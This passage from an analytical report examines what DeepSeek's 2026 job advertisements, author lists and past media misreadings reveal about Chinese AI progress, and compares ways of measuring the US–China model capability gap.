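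About 93% of the postings that named a place were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. In the United States, San Francisco alone had about 85% of the leading laboratories' postings. An advertisement for a job in a city where the company has no office is therefore more informative than one for another job in Beijing.

The size of the gap in required experience depends on how one counts. The Chinese companies required 1.6 years of experience on average, and the American ones 5.5. Among postings that state a number, the averages are 3.4 and 5.5, so nearly half of the gap disappears. If both Chinese averages cover the same postings, more than half of those postings must have counted as zero. Companies aimed only about 20% of their engineering jobs at students, so most of the zeros were probably advertisements that did not mention experience, which does not mean the companies wanted beginners. The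 study's notes are inconsistent about whether it included such advertisements. Some of the remaining gap is due to government policy and law, since Chinese universities treat campus recruitment as the main route to work for graduates, while recruiting only recent graduates may be illegal in the United States.

### DeepSeek's hiring in 2026

DeepSeek is a good test of what advertisements can predict, because reporters followed its hiring all year. In January it was looking for people to build a multilingual search engine that accepted text, images and audio, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek is looking for AI search engineers*, citing Bloomberg. It also wanted engineers for agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. On 24 March, Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported 17 new postings, many of them for agent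 specialists.

In April DeepSeek advertised senior data-centre jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with plentiful electricity and a cool climate. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) treated this as a move away from relying on software alone, which overlooks the two computing clusters of High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. However, a site with its own construction managers was new.

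In May DeepSeek began hiring for its Harness team. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools, edit files and run programs. *China's DeepSeek Starts Hiring for Agent Harness Team* (Liu, 2026) reported that the team would build a desktop agent, but DeepSeek did not disclose its form. A senior researcher, Chen Deli, wrote on social media that the aim was to "benchmark against Claude Code", Anthropic's coding agent. So outsiders learned the team's purpose as much from this public statement as from the advertisements. DeepSeek had set up the team in March, the month Cui joined, about two months before the first advertisements for it.

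On 25 June, DeepSeek announced on its WeChat public account that it wanted to at least double the size of every department. The notice covered 33 positions, while Wu and colleagues had found 47 DeepSeek postings two days earlier. Positions and postings may be counted differently, but the number of advertisements alone would not have revealed the planned expansion.

The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported the notice at 23:44 that night, and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026) had the news in English by 10:21 the next morning. Chinese readers were less than eleven hours ahead, but 新京报's *DeepSeek发布招聘信息，包含算法、运维、职能部门等七大类* (2026) also highlighted a "Frontier researcher" job on continual learning (models that keep learning after training) and self-evolution. Liu (2026), in *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*, did not mention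 this job. It probably had more to do with future capability than most of the other positions, although its title does not show how far the research has got.

The next large round came on 7 September, when Cui advertised about 150 engineering jobs on X for people with two to ten years' experience. Cui said DeepSeek's data, training work and user numbers were growing sharply and its existing systems might not cope (Liu, *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*). *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) notes that none of the jobs was in research and quotes a Chinese analyst who saw competition moving from training models to building systems. One team leader's post can't support such a broad conclusion, especially as DeepSeek had advertised for deep learning researchers in June. The shift to experienced candidates is more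 telling, because Liang Wenfeng said in 2023 that he hired mainly recent graduates.

### An agent that finds security holes?

The most ambitious interpretation of these advertisements is *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities*, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) published on its website, The Strategist, on 2 July 2026. It relies mainly on one listing, for a "Code Agent Data Engineer", which included a "Cybersecurity Special Project" speciality for people who can write code that exploits software flaws and who think like attackers. ASPI concluded that DeepSeek planned an agent able to find vulnerabilities, and connected the plan to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with such abilities. The release of Mythos in April had reportedly shocked DeepSeek into raising money.

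The listing is good evidence that DeepSeek was training and testing models on security tasks, but the company's reasons are less clear. The engineers were to design tests and train agents to spot vulnerabilities. A company might do this to build a hacking tool, to make the code its models write safer, or to learn how dangerous its models had become. ASPI noted that the listing gave no further details about the project's purpose.

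ASPI's other inferences are weaker. DeepSeek wanted search engineers who could handle "different languages and regions and different content ecosystems", which ASPI took to mean that answers would vary with the politics of the user's country. Any company that builds a search engine for many languages has to solve the same problem, so the phrase is poor evidence of political tailoring. ASPI also described DeepSeek as turning into a commercial developer, but Wu and colleagues had found only one sales job among DeepSeek's 47 postings.

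### How the inferences turned out

The table scores what people inferred from the advertisements, or what DeepSeek announced with them, against what had appeared by 5 December 2026. Lead times start at the first known press report, so the advertisements may have been public a little earlier.

| Reported | Inference or plan | What had appeared | Result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | A search engine for many languages and kinds of input | Search tools for outside developers, 19 October | Partial hit | 263 days |
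| 29 January | AI agents | DeepSeek Harness, 13 August | Hit | 196 days |
| 15 April | A data centre in Ulanqab | Nothing in operation | Open | – |
| 21 May | A rival to Claude Code | DeepSeek Harness, 13 August | Hit | 84 days |
| 21 May | A desktop agent | Only a preview for developers | Open | – |
| 25 June | At least twice as many staff | No published headcount | Unknown | – |
| 2 July | A coding agent with cybersecurity skills | DeepSeek Harness and an updated V4-Pro, 13 August | Probable hit | 42 days |

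All three hits depend on releases from the same day. DeepSeek launched version 0.1 of its harness together with the official version of V4-Pro, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Harness launches as open source rival to Claude Code* described the harness in the terms Chen had used in May. The harness was a free developer preview, and its GitHub page collected 33,000 stars (similar to likes) within hours, according to i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable*.

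The prediction about search was only partly right. In October DeepSeek opened its own search engine to developers (TechNode, *DeepSeek launches web search and page-fetching APIs for AI agents*, 2026). But its chatbot could search the web before 2026, so the January advertisements were partly for improving an existing feature. DeepSeek also did not launch a new search site for the public.

ASPI's forecast appeared to do well. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), the August model had mixed results on general tests but was impressive at detecting vulnerabilities. Earlier, DeepSeek had reported better scores for the smaller V4-Flash on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, and eWeek's *DeepSeek Opens V4-Flash API Public Beta With Major AI Agent Upgrade* attributed all the gains to the last stages of training. Someone hired through the June advertisements could hardly have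 made much difference by mid-August. The work must have been well under way when DeepSeek posted them, so they were better evidence of current work than of future plans.

The forecast was also easy to make, because a model that improves at coding usually improves at finding bugs, including dangerous ones. By September, DeepSeek was comparing its CyberGym scores with those of Moonshot and Z.ai, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), so other Chinese laboratories' models had scores on the same test. A coding agent was also easy to forecast, since ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had coding products by May.

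A more serious weakness is that nobody set a deadline, so none of these inferences could fail. With a six-month deadline, and leaving out the staff target, only two of the six inferences would have come true in time, the rival to Claude Code and the cybersecurity agent. The January forecast of agents would have missed the deadline by about two weeks. Six months is too short to build a data centre, so each kind of advertisement needs its own deadline.

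The Ulanqab advertisements may give the longest warning. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* relays a Bloomberg report that part of a one-gigawatt campus should open by the end of 2027, though DeepSeek has not announced the project. If the schedule holds, the April advertisements will have appeared about 20 months before the opening. They are also more relevant to capability jumps than the advertisements for product jobs, because Liang told investors that computing power was what held DeepSeek back. In August DeepSeek asked for people who knew sites ranging from single rooms to "gigawatt-scale campuses", according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026). That fits the Bloomberg report but doesn't independently confirm it, because such a wide range would cover almost any data centre.

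We cannot tell whether DeepSeek has met its staff target. ASPI put the company at roughly 300 people in July, so hiring all 150 engineers would achieve half of the promised doubling. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) described rapid growth in October, citing a Chinese report, but gave no total.

A missing advertisement can also mislead. Wu and colleagues' list of what each company was hiring for included no voice or speech jobs at DeepSeek in June. On 13 November, 143 days later, DeepSeek (2026) offered developers speech recognition and speech synthesis. The company may have already finished that work by June, or given it to existing staff. The list did include a DeepSeek job under role-play and companion products, but the company's list of 2026 releases includes no such product. That could be a false alarm, or the job may only have concerned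 how the chatbot talks to people.

DeepSeek's newest postings, from 1 December, are for staff to work on agents that do office work and agents that operate desktop software. The staff will look for weaknesses, design tests and build training data, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026). If the Harness team is a guide, DeepSeek has already started on both kinds of agent, and an analyst could reasonably expect a first version of at least one within six months.

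### The people already hired

A company's job advertisements describe the people it wants to hire, while the author lists on its papers show who already works there. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free research catalogue, to look up the 223 people listed as authors on five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and R1's release. They found profiles for 211 and past employers or universities for 201.

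Of those 201 researchers, 111 (55%) had worked and studied only in China, and 197 had some Chinese affiliation. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, 31 of them for a single year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can train first-rate AI researchers at home and that American export controls alone can't preserve the American lead.

They also disputed the idea that DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, against a median of 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1, but scored slightly higher on a measure of how consistently others cite a researcher's papers. This is consistent with Epoch's finding that Chinese laboratories ask for little work experience, since a new PhD graduate may have many publications and no work experience.

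The study's data on individual careers is less reliable. OpenAlex assembles its profiles automatically, and short Chinese names are easy to confuse when written in the Latin alphabet. Zegart and Johnston list Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang among seven researchers who moved to the United States and stayed, yet both co-authored all five DeepSeek papers. They also show Liang moving repeatedly between the two countries, which does not match the usual accounts of his life. The American institutions in the study include a children's hospital, Pfizer and a charity for infants. At least some of these entries almost certainly belong to other people.

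Such errors add foreign experience and citations that the real authors never had. The true share trained only in China is therefore probably above 55%, which strengthens the study's main conclusion, but the claim about experience becomes weaker. Leaving out the 22 authors without usable data also makes the rest look more senior, because those 22 were probably junior. The lists also include people who aren't researchers, such as the 30 people the V3 report credits for labelling data and the 17 it credits for business and compliance. Zegart and Johnston describe the five papers as DeepSeek's whole published output, although DeepSeekMath is missing. The study missed no names as a result, since that paper's authors also worked on R1.

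The study came out three months after R1, but anyone could have used the author lists earlier to measure DeepSeek's growth. The first paper had 86 authors in January 2024, the V2 report 156 in May and the V3 report 197 in December. The rise looks steeper than it was, because DeepSeek left business, compliance and data-labelling staff off the first list. The number of research and engineering authors went from 86 to about 107 and then 150, an increase of roughly three-quarters in eleven months. The same count in the report on DeepSeek's next flagship would show how much the research staff grew after the June 2026 announcement.

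## Where did past misreadings of Chinese AI come from?

The muddled career records in the Hoover study did little harm, because its main conclusion still held. Other errors about Chinese AI reached newspapers, investors and Congress. Of seven well-documented ones, four made China look stronger or more efficient than it was, and three made it look weaker. Mistranslation was not the main cause of any of the seven.

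### Parameters mistaken for ability

On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a partly state-funded research institute, presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, then the best-known language model, had 175 billion. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, compared the two but warned that numbers "don't tell a full story". The article also explained that BAAI had trained the model with FastMoE, its own software for mixtures of experts. Other outlets repeated the numbers without the warning. Tom's Hardware's *China Says WuDao 2.0 AI Is an Even Better Conversationalist than OpenAI* described Wu Dao as probably better than the American models because it had more parameters. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described it as seemingly able to do everything GPT-3 could, and more.

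Tsinghua KEG, the university group behind Wu Dao, wrote in its 2022 post *GLM-130B* that it had extended a 4.8-billion-parameter model with 480 experts. Copying the whole model 480 times would give 2.3 trillion parameters, more than Wu Dao's 1.75 trillion, so the group must have copied about three-quarters of the original model. A router usually sends each token to one or two experts. If Wu Dao's did the same, the model used between 4.8 and 8.4 billion parameters per token. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion, at least 20 times as many.

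Google's Switch Transformer, already public when Wu Dao launched, was a fairer comparison. It was also a mixture of experts and had 1.6 trillion parameters, so Wu Dao was 9% larger. Size was also a poor guide to performance. At the same event, BAAI announced that its image generator, CogView, had beaten OpenAI's DALL-E with only about a third as many parameters. The records that Du listed belonged to smaller models like CogView, which BAAI presented under the Wu Dao name, so readers who credited them to the giant model were mistaken.

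The Tsinghua group itself did not think it had overtaken GPT-3. In December 2021 it decided to train a conventional model with 130 billion parameters, and it wrote that a mixture of experts performs worse than a conventional model of the same total size. By July 2022 the new model, GLM-130B, had scored 44.8% on a broad test of knowledge, 0.9 points more than GPT-3, which was then two years old.

Dismissing Wu Dao altogether would also have been a mistake. Although the launch was a bad indicator of how capable Chinese models were in 2021, it was useful for predicting who would build later ones. Tang Jie, who presented Wu Dao's test results, went on to lead the GLM-130B project, and Zhipu, the company he co-founded, lent the chips for it.

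A year after Wu Dao, a new Chinese model was reported to have a hundred times as many parameters. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* (2022) reported that Chinese scientists had used a new Sunway supercomputer to train BaGuaLu, a model with 174 trillion parameters that was "as sophisticated as a human brain". The Independent's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer* repeated the story.

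BaGuaLu is software for training models. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, its developers used it in an initial test to train a model with 1.93 trillion parameters, about a ninetieth of the number in the headlines. They also showed that it could handle models with 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion parameters. Showing this requires fitting the model into the machine's memory and running enough steps to measure the speed. Producing a useful model requires training on an enormous amount of text, which takes far longer.

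The developers had encouraged the comparison by putting "brain scale" in the title of their English-language conference paper. The model had about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but that doesn't show how sophisticated it was. A team member confirmed to the South China Morning Post that the presentation was authentic, but its authenticity didn't show that the newspaper had interpreted it correctly.

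The news about the computer was more useful. The South China Morning Post put it on a par with Frontier, the American supercomputer that had just topped the world ranking, and The Independent noted that Chinese institutions no longer sent results to that ranking. So China probably had more computing power than the public list showed. It is less clear how much this helped Chinese language models. In spring 2022 the Tsinghua group got its code for GLM-130B running on Sunway and two other Chinese platforms, but trained the model on 768 Nvidia chips.

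### A Chinese paper about breaking codes

The 2024 story about a quantum computer breaking military encryption came from a paper in Chinese, so although it was not about AI, it is the best test of whether language caused the error.

RSA, a common encryption method, relies on a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. Keys in ordinary use have at least 2,048 bits. In *Quantum Annealing Public Key Cryptographic Attack Algorithm Based on D-Wave Advantage*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a machine from the Canadian company D-Wave to factor the 22-bit number 2,269,753. By relying more on ordinary computing, they also factored a 50-bit number.

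A pocket calculator is enough for the smaller number. The first whole number above its square root is 1,507, and:

1,507² − 2,269,753 = 1,296 = 36²

2,269,753 = (1,507 − 36) × (1,507 + 36) = 1,471 × 1,543

This trick works on the first try because the two primes are close together. Dividing by each prime in turn would find the answer in fewer than 250 steps.

The Chinese Journal of Computers published the paper in May 2024, and the uproar came in October. By then the same Shanghai University group had written about three ciphers of another type, substitution–permutation networks, which repeatedly swap and shuffle pieces of a message. AES, which protects much government and commercial data, has the same general design but was not among the three. According to The Wire China (2025), the South China Morning Post reported the work first, under the headline "Chinese scientists hack military grade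 encryption on quantum computer: paper". The word "military" probably came from AES, which advertisers often call military-grade.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese scientists use quantum computers to crack military-grade encryption* then merged the two papers, attaching the title of the RSA paper to the claims about the three ciphers. It also wrongly described RSA as a substitution–permutation network. The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Scientists Report Using Quantum Computer to Hack Military-grade Encryption* was more careful. It mentioned that the researchers had not cracked any specific passcodes and had acknowledged problems with interference and immature hardware.

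Cryptographers debunked the story within days, some without being able to read Chinese. When ch862 (2024), in *Are adiabatic quantum computers (like D-Wave) a threat?*, asked about the papers on a mailing list of the American standards agency, Sam Jaques replied that he could not read Mandarin but had machine-translated a table's column headings. One heading came out as "logical qubits", and the entry under it for the 50-bit number was 10. Jaques concluded that the researchers had used ordinary computers to shrink the problem until almost nothing was left for the quantum machine. Since D-Wave advertises thousands of qubits, he wondered why they had not tried a slightly bigger number, and guessed that it did not work.

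Another participant, Xavier Bonnetain, had not seen the paper on the three ciphers either. From the descriptions, he judged that the attacks worked only on weakened versions with fewer rounds of shuffling, that ordinary computers could already carry them out, and that they had no implications for AES. *An Innovative Algorithm for Attacking Symmetric Ciphers Using D-Wave Quantum Annealing* (Pei, Hong and Xia, 2025), a later English paper from the group, fits his assessment. Its main result is recovering a full key for the Heys cipher, a small cipher used in introductory teaching.

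D-Wave told TechTarget that there had been no breakthrough, although it had a commercial reason to welcome talk of one (*Experts slam Chinese research on quantum encryption attack*). Schneier (2024), in *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems with a Quantum Computer*, thought that the original news article "wasn't bad" and that others had exaggerated it.

HSToday's *No, Chinese Did Not Crack RSA With Quantum (Yet)* (2025) lists several similar alarms:

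| Headlines | What Chinese researchers had done |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Factored a 48-bit number and claimed that a larger quantum computer could manage 2,048 bits |
| October 2024 | Factored 22-bit and 50-bit numbers, and attacked three ciphers |
| December 2024 | Factored a 2,048-bit number of a special, much easier kind |
| April 2025 | Factored a 90-bit number |
| June 2025 | Nothing new: the story was about the paper of May 2024 |

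An analyst who counted headlines would have recorded the May 2024 paper twice, once five months late and once thirteen months late. HSToday suspects that the Shanghai group chose some of its titles knowing how Western media would react. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues boast of D-Wave's "realistic attack capabilities", but they also give the size of both numbers, in Chinese and English, and do not mention the military.

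### Reasons to think China would stay behind

Baidu, the search company, was the first large Chinese company to present a rival to ChatGPT. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, introduced Ernie Bot with recorded demonstrations, and the company's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. They recovered the next day, after brokers had tried the chatbot. The poor impression lasted longer, and it matched what Chinese officials were saying. According to The Nation's *China’s Race to Become an AI Superpower* (2023), the science minister, Wang Zhigang, had acknowledged that month that China "must wait" for results like ChatGPT's.

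The doubts about Baidu were justified, since it has fallen behind the leading Chinese developers. But Western headlines mistakenly treated Ernie Bot as China's answer to ChatGPT, when it was only Baidu's. Few commentators said outright that Baidu's weakness meant China was weak in AI, so it is hard to tell how many believed it, but the framing made it easy to overlook other Chinese companies. On 11 April, less than four weeks after Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, Alibaba presented its own chatbot and High-Flyer announced that it would build large models.

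A country's position at the frontier depends on its best laboratory, so when many laboratories are trying, one failure is weak evidence about the country. Suppose 20 Chinese laboratories each had a 10% chance of catching up with the Americans within two years. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The true figure would be lower because the laboratories shared handicaps, especially the shortage of chips. Even so, a forecaster who lowered the estimate for Baidu after March 2023 should have lowered the estimate for China by much less.

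The most careful sceptical argument that year was *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, which Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding (2023) published in *Foreign Affairs* in June. It opened with the warning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the Senate in May that regulation might slow American industry and let China or somebody else move ahead. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese language models were behind and still depended largely on American research and technology. Chinese developers also already faced much stricter political and regulatory limits, and worse economic conditions, than their American competitors. They concluded that China did not look "poised to surge ahead" and that fear of China was a bad reason to leave American AI unregulated.

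Much of this held up. Three and a half years later, Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap but have not taken the lead, and they still depend on American technology. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and it built R1 after OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models worked. In research the dependence is now less one-sided, since laboratories elsewhere have adopted DeepSeek's training method, GRPO.

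The argument about regulation was weaker. On 11 April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft would have required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, which is almost impossible for a model that learns from the web. The final version, in July, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted research and any service that the Chinese public could not use. Baidu still had to wait until 31 August to open Ernie Bot to everyone, 168 days after its launch, so the rules did delay consumer products, but they slowed research much less.

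Censorship also turned out to matter less for capability than many people expected. It affects what a model will say about Chinese politics, but R1's gains came from mathematics and code, where the Party does not dictate answers. Toner, Xiao and Ding did not claim that censorship would stop Chinese models from improving, or forecast that the gap would stay wide, though the word "illusion" in their essay's title made it easy to read the essay that way.

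Ding made a related argument that people could also mistake for a forecast about frontier models. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower because it was poor at diffusion, the spread of new technology through the economy. An article in China Leadership Monitor similarly criticised a report by Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for judging China by its growing strength in AI research. A country can build an excellent model that its factories and hospitals hardly use, so R1 neither confirmed nor refuted this argument.

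### What $5.6 million paid for

The arguments over DeepSeek's costs began with a number that DeepSeek had explained in plain English. At the assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the V3 report's total breaks down as follows:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on long texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training to follow instructions and answer questions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
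| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The assumed rent represents the cost of the chips and electricity during those hours. The sum excludes salaries, data and DeepSeek's earlier research. Buying the 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the reported figure.

The figure became famous only after R1, when people attached it to the wrong model. The notes to Adam Thierer's testimony at an April 2025 House hearing on DeepSeek list some of the coverage, including a 28 January Sky News headline about matching American rivals "at fraction of cost". CyberScoop recalled the shock at the idea that R1 had cost only $6 million to build, then explained that this was the cost of R1's final training run and left out the much larger cost of the underlying model. That correction was wrong, because nearly all of the $5.6 million was for the underlying model,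 V3. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000. Together they come to $5.87 million, so "$6 million" was about right for the final training of both models but far too low for everything that led up to them.

Comparisons with American models raised another problem. Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* set the V3 figure beside an estimate of about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, which makes V3 look 14 times cheaper. But GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling quickly. For the April hearing, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, instead compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed about as well and had reportedly finished training around eight months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said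 that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Fist thought V3 was probably still cheaper to train. The saving was probably several times smaller, though, than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests.

Some people ignored the cost of DeepSeek's equipment, and others made the opposite mistake of counting all of it toward one model. Windows Central relayed a claim that R1 had cost DeepSeek $1.6 billion in hardware, including 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Both numbers came from SemiAnalysis, which was estimating what DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent on all their servers over several years. Running 50,000 chips for a year would supply 438 million GPU hours, and V3's final training run was equivalent to 0.6% of that. So DeepSeek could have had a huge stock of chips and still trained V3 cheaply.

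If DeepSeek had spent 5% of those hours on experiments and failed runs, that computing time would have cost about $44 million at $2 an hour, roughly eight times the published figure. Nobody outside the company knows the real share.

The chip count rests on weaker evidence than the training figures. High-Flyer had publicly described its 10,000 A100s, but these belong to an older generation than Hopper. SemiAnalysis presented its Hopper count as its own belief and did not publish purchase records. It broke the 50,000 down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, which Nvidia had weakened much further than the H800 to comply with American export rules. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the American company Scale AI, had spoken on television of about 50,000 H100s. That many H100s would provide far more computing power and would imply large-scale smuggling, because the United States had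 banned sales of the H100 to China since 2022. The 2,048 H800s in the V3 report are consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate but can't confirm the total.

A count of Nvidia chips also leaves out Chinese ones. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another witness at the April hearing, linked DeepSeek's progress to Huawei's gains in chipmaking. Huawei's chips had little to do with V3, but they matter for later models.

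### Sorting the errors by cause

The last column of the table gives a judgement about somebody who could read Chinese well but had no training in computing.

| Case | How China looked | Main cause | Would this reader have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Stronger | Missing technical knowledge | No |
| BaGuaLu | Stronger | A plan read as a result | No |
| Quantum paper | Stronger | Missing technical knowledge | Partly |
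| Ernie Bot | Weaker | One company standing for a country | Yes |
| Regulation and censorship | Weaker | A plan read as a result | No |
| $5.6 million for R1 | More efficient | Missing technical knowledge | No |
| $1.6 billion for R1 | Less efficient | Missing technical knowledge | No |

The reader would have clearly caught only the error about Ernie Bot, because the Chinese press was full of other companies' plans that spring. Those reports would have shown that Baidu was one of many, but not which of the others would succeed. In the quantum case, the reader could have noticed that the paper Tom's Hardware named was about RSA and did not mention the military. Judging whether a 50-bit number was impressive would have required knowing a little cryptography.

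Knowing Chinese would not have helped with BaGuaLu or either of the cost figures, because the original documents were in English. It did not keep the sceptics of 2023 from being wrong either. Ding, for one, publishes a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, as he explains in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. Nobody could have read the final rules in June, because the regulator did not publish them until July.

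A reader with technical training and no Chinese could have caught five of the seven misreadings, all except Ernie Bot and the argument about regulation, and Jaques did catch the one about the quantum paper. But the sample is biased in this reader's favour, because English-speaking experts exposed most of these errors, and they are good at finding the kind they can check in English. A mistranslated sentence in an obscure Chinese interview could mislead analysts unnoticed for years, as the probable confusion of Mythos with "MILES" in Liang Wenfeng's leaked talk might have done.

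Incentives helped most of these errors spread, though the table does not list them as a main cause. BAAI's big numbers brought it attention, which Du thought was useful for hiring and business. American companies that wanted lighter regulation had a reason to stress China's strength, and people who wanted more regulation had a reason to play it down. But motives alone do not show who is wrong. Toner sat on OpenAI's board when she and her co-authors disputed its chief executive's warning, yet their account of where Chinese models stood in 2023 was largely correct.

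## How good are forecasts of Chinese AI, and what must an indicator beat?

Whether Toner and her co-authors were right about Chinese models in 2023 depends on how one measures the gap with American models, and different measures give different results. In 2026 commentators' estimates of the gap ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. To test whether job advertisements or code help forecast Chinese progress, an analyst first has to choose a measure, and then find out how well a forecaster could do without any Chinese sources.

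### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful measure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI can use a model's ECI score to predict its performance on each benchmark. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

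Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the start of 2026, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap was with GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

This gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears, then grows by a day each day until the next one. By the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, the gap was 7.1 months on 15 July, when the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. It fell to 4.4 months the next day, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

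Many people took this drop to mean that China had caught up. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on 17 July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By late November the mood had reversed, and Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch's rule would also have given nine months if no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 on the ECI by 5 December. The true figure may be lower, because Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent have all released new models since the summer.

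Estimates for a single model differ for other reasons. The US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. V4 scored 149.2 on the ECI, just under GPT-5, which came out 260 days (8.5 months) earlier. But the one-point tolerance counts V4 as GPT-5's equal, so the gap is measured from GPT-5 Pro, which came out 199 days (6.5 months) earlier. The margin of error of V4's score allows for a gap of six months but not three. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4, scored higher, at 151.0, so China as a whole was about five months behind.

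Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, and since January 2026 the open ones have lagged by four months on average. People often quote this as the Chinese gap, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. The average difference in score was eight points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. Epoch likens that difference to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 259 days apart. The four-month lag is therefore hard to reconcile with the eight-point difference, and I would not use the lag to predict a date. In October 2025, the same comparison gave a lag of three months and a difference of seven points.

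Gaps given as percentages, like the 2.7% that Caixin Global reported from Stanford, are even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence series in which the gap fell from an average of 10–15% over the previous year to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's "lowest on record" figure of around 3% in October seems more likely to be a later point in this series than a rounding of Stanford's figure.

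A percentage gap between two scores is meaningful only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, which is 3.2% below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time. Subtracting 100 from both scores would raise the gap to 8.2%, even though the models are the same. Measured in time, the gap would still be between four and five months.

The measured gap depends as much on the test as on the unit. On the leaderboard behind the 2.7%, users would prefer the American model's answer only 56% of the time. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001 (May 2026), describes a chart of test results on which the American lead was 450 points. If that scale also works like chess ratings, the American model would win 93% of the time. The chart's origin is unclear, so I would not rely on it, but the contrast is plausible because everyday questions rarely challenge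 the best models.

The index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed the smallest gap of all in July and one of the largest in December. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. scaling01 attributes the difference to the index giving 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do well. After OpenAI's next release, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the index and Kimi K3 scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*.

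By 8 December the ten best models on the Artificial Analysis index were all American. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) put the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, at 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Artificial Analysis has since changed the test, giving 60% of the weight to non-public questions, so the January and December gaps aren't strictly comparable. But the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese one by one.

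### The simplest forecast

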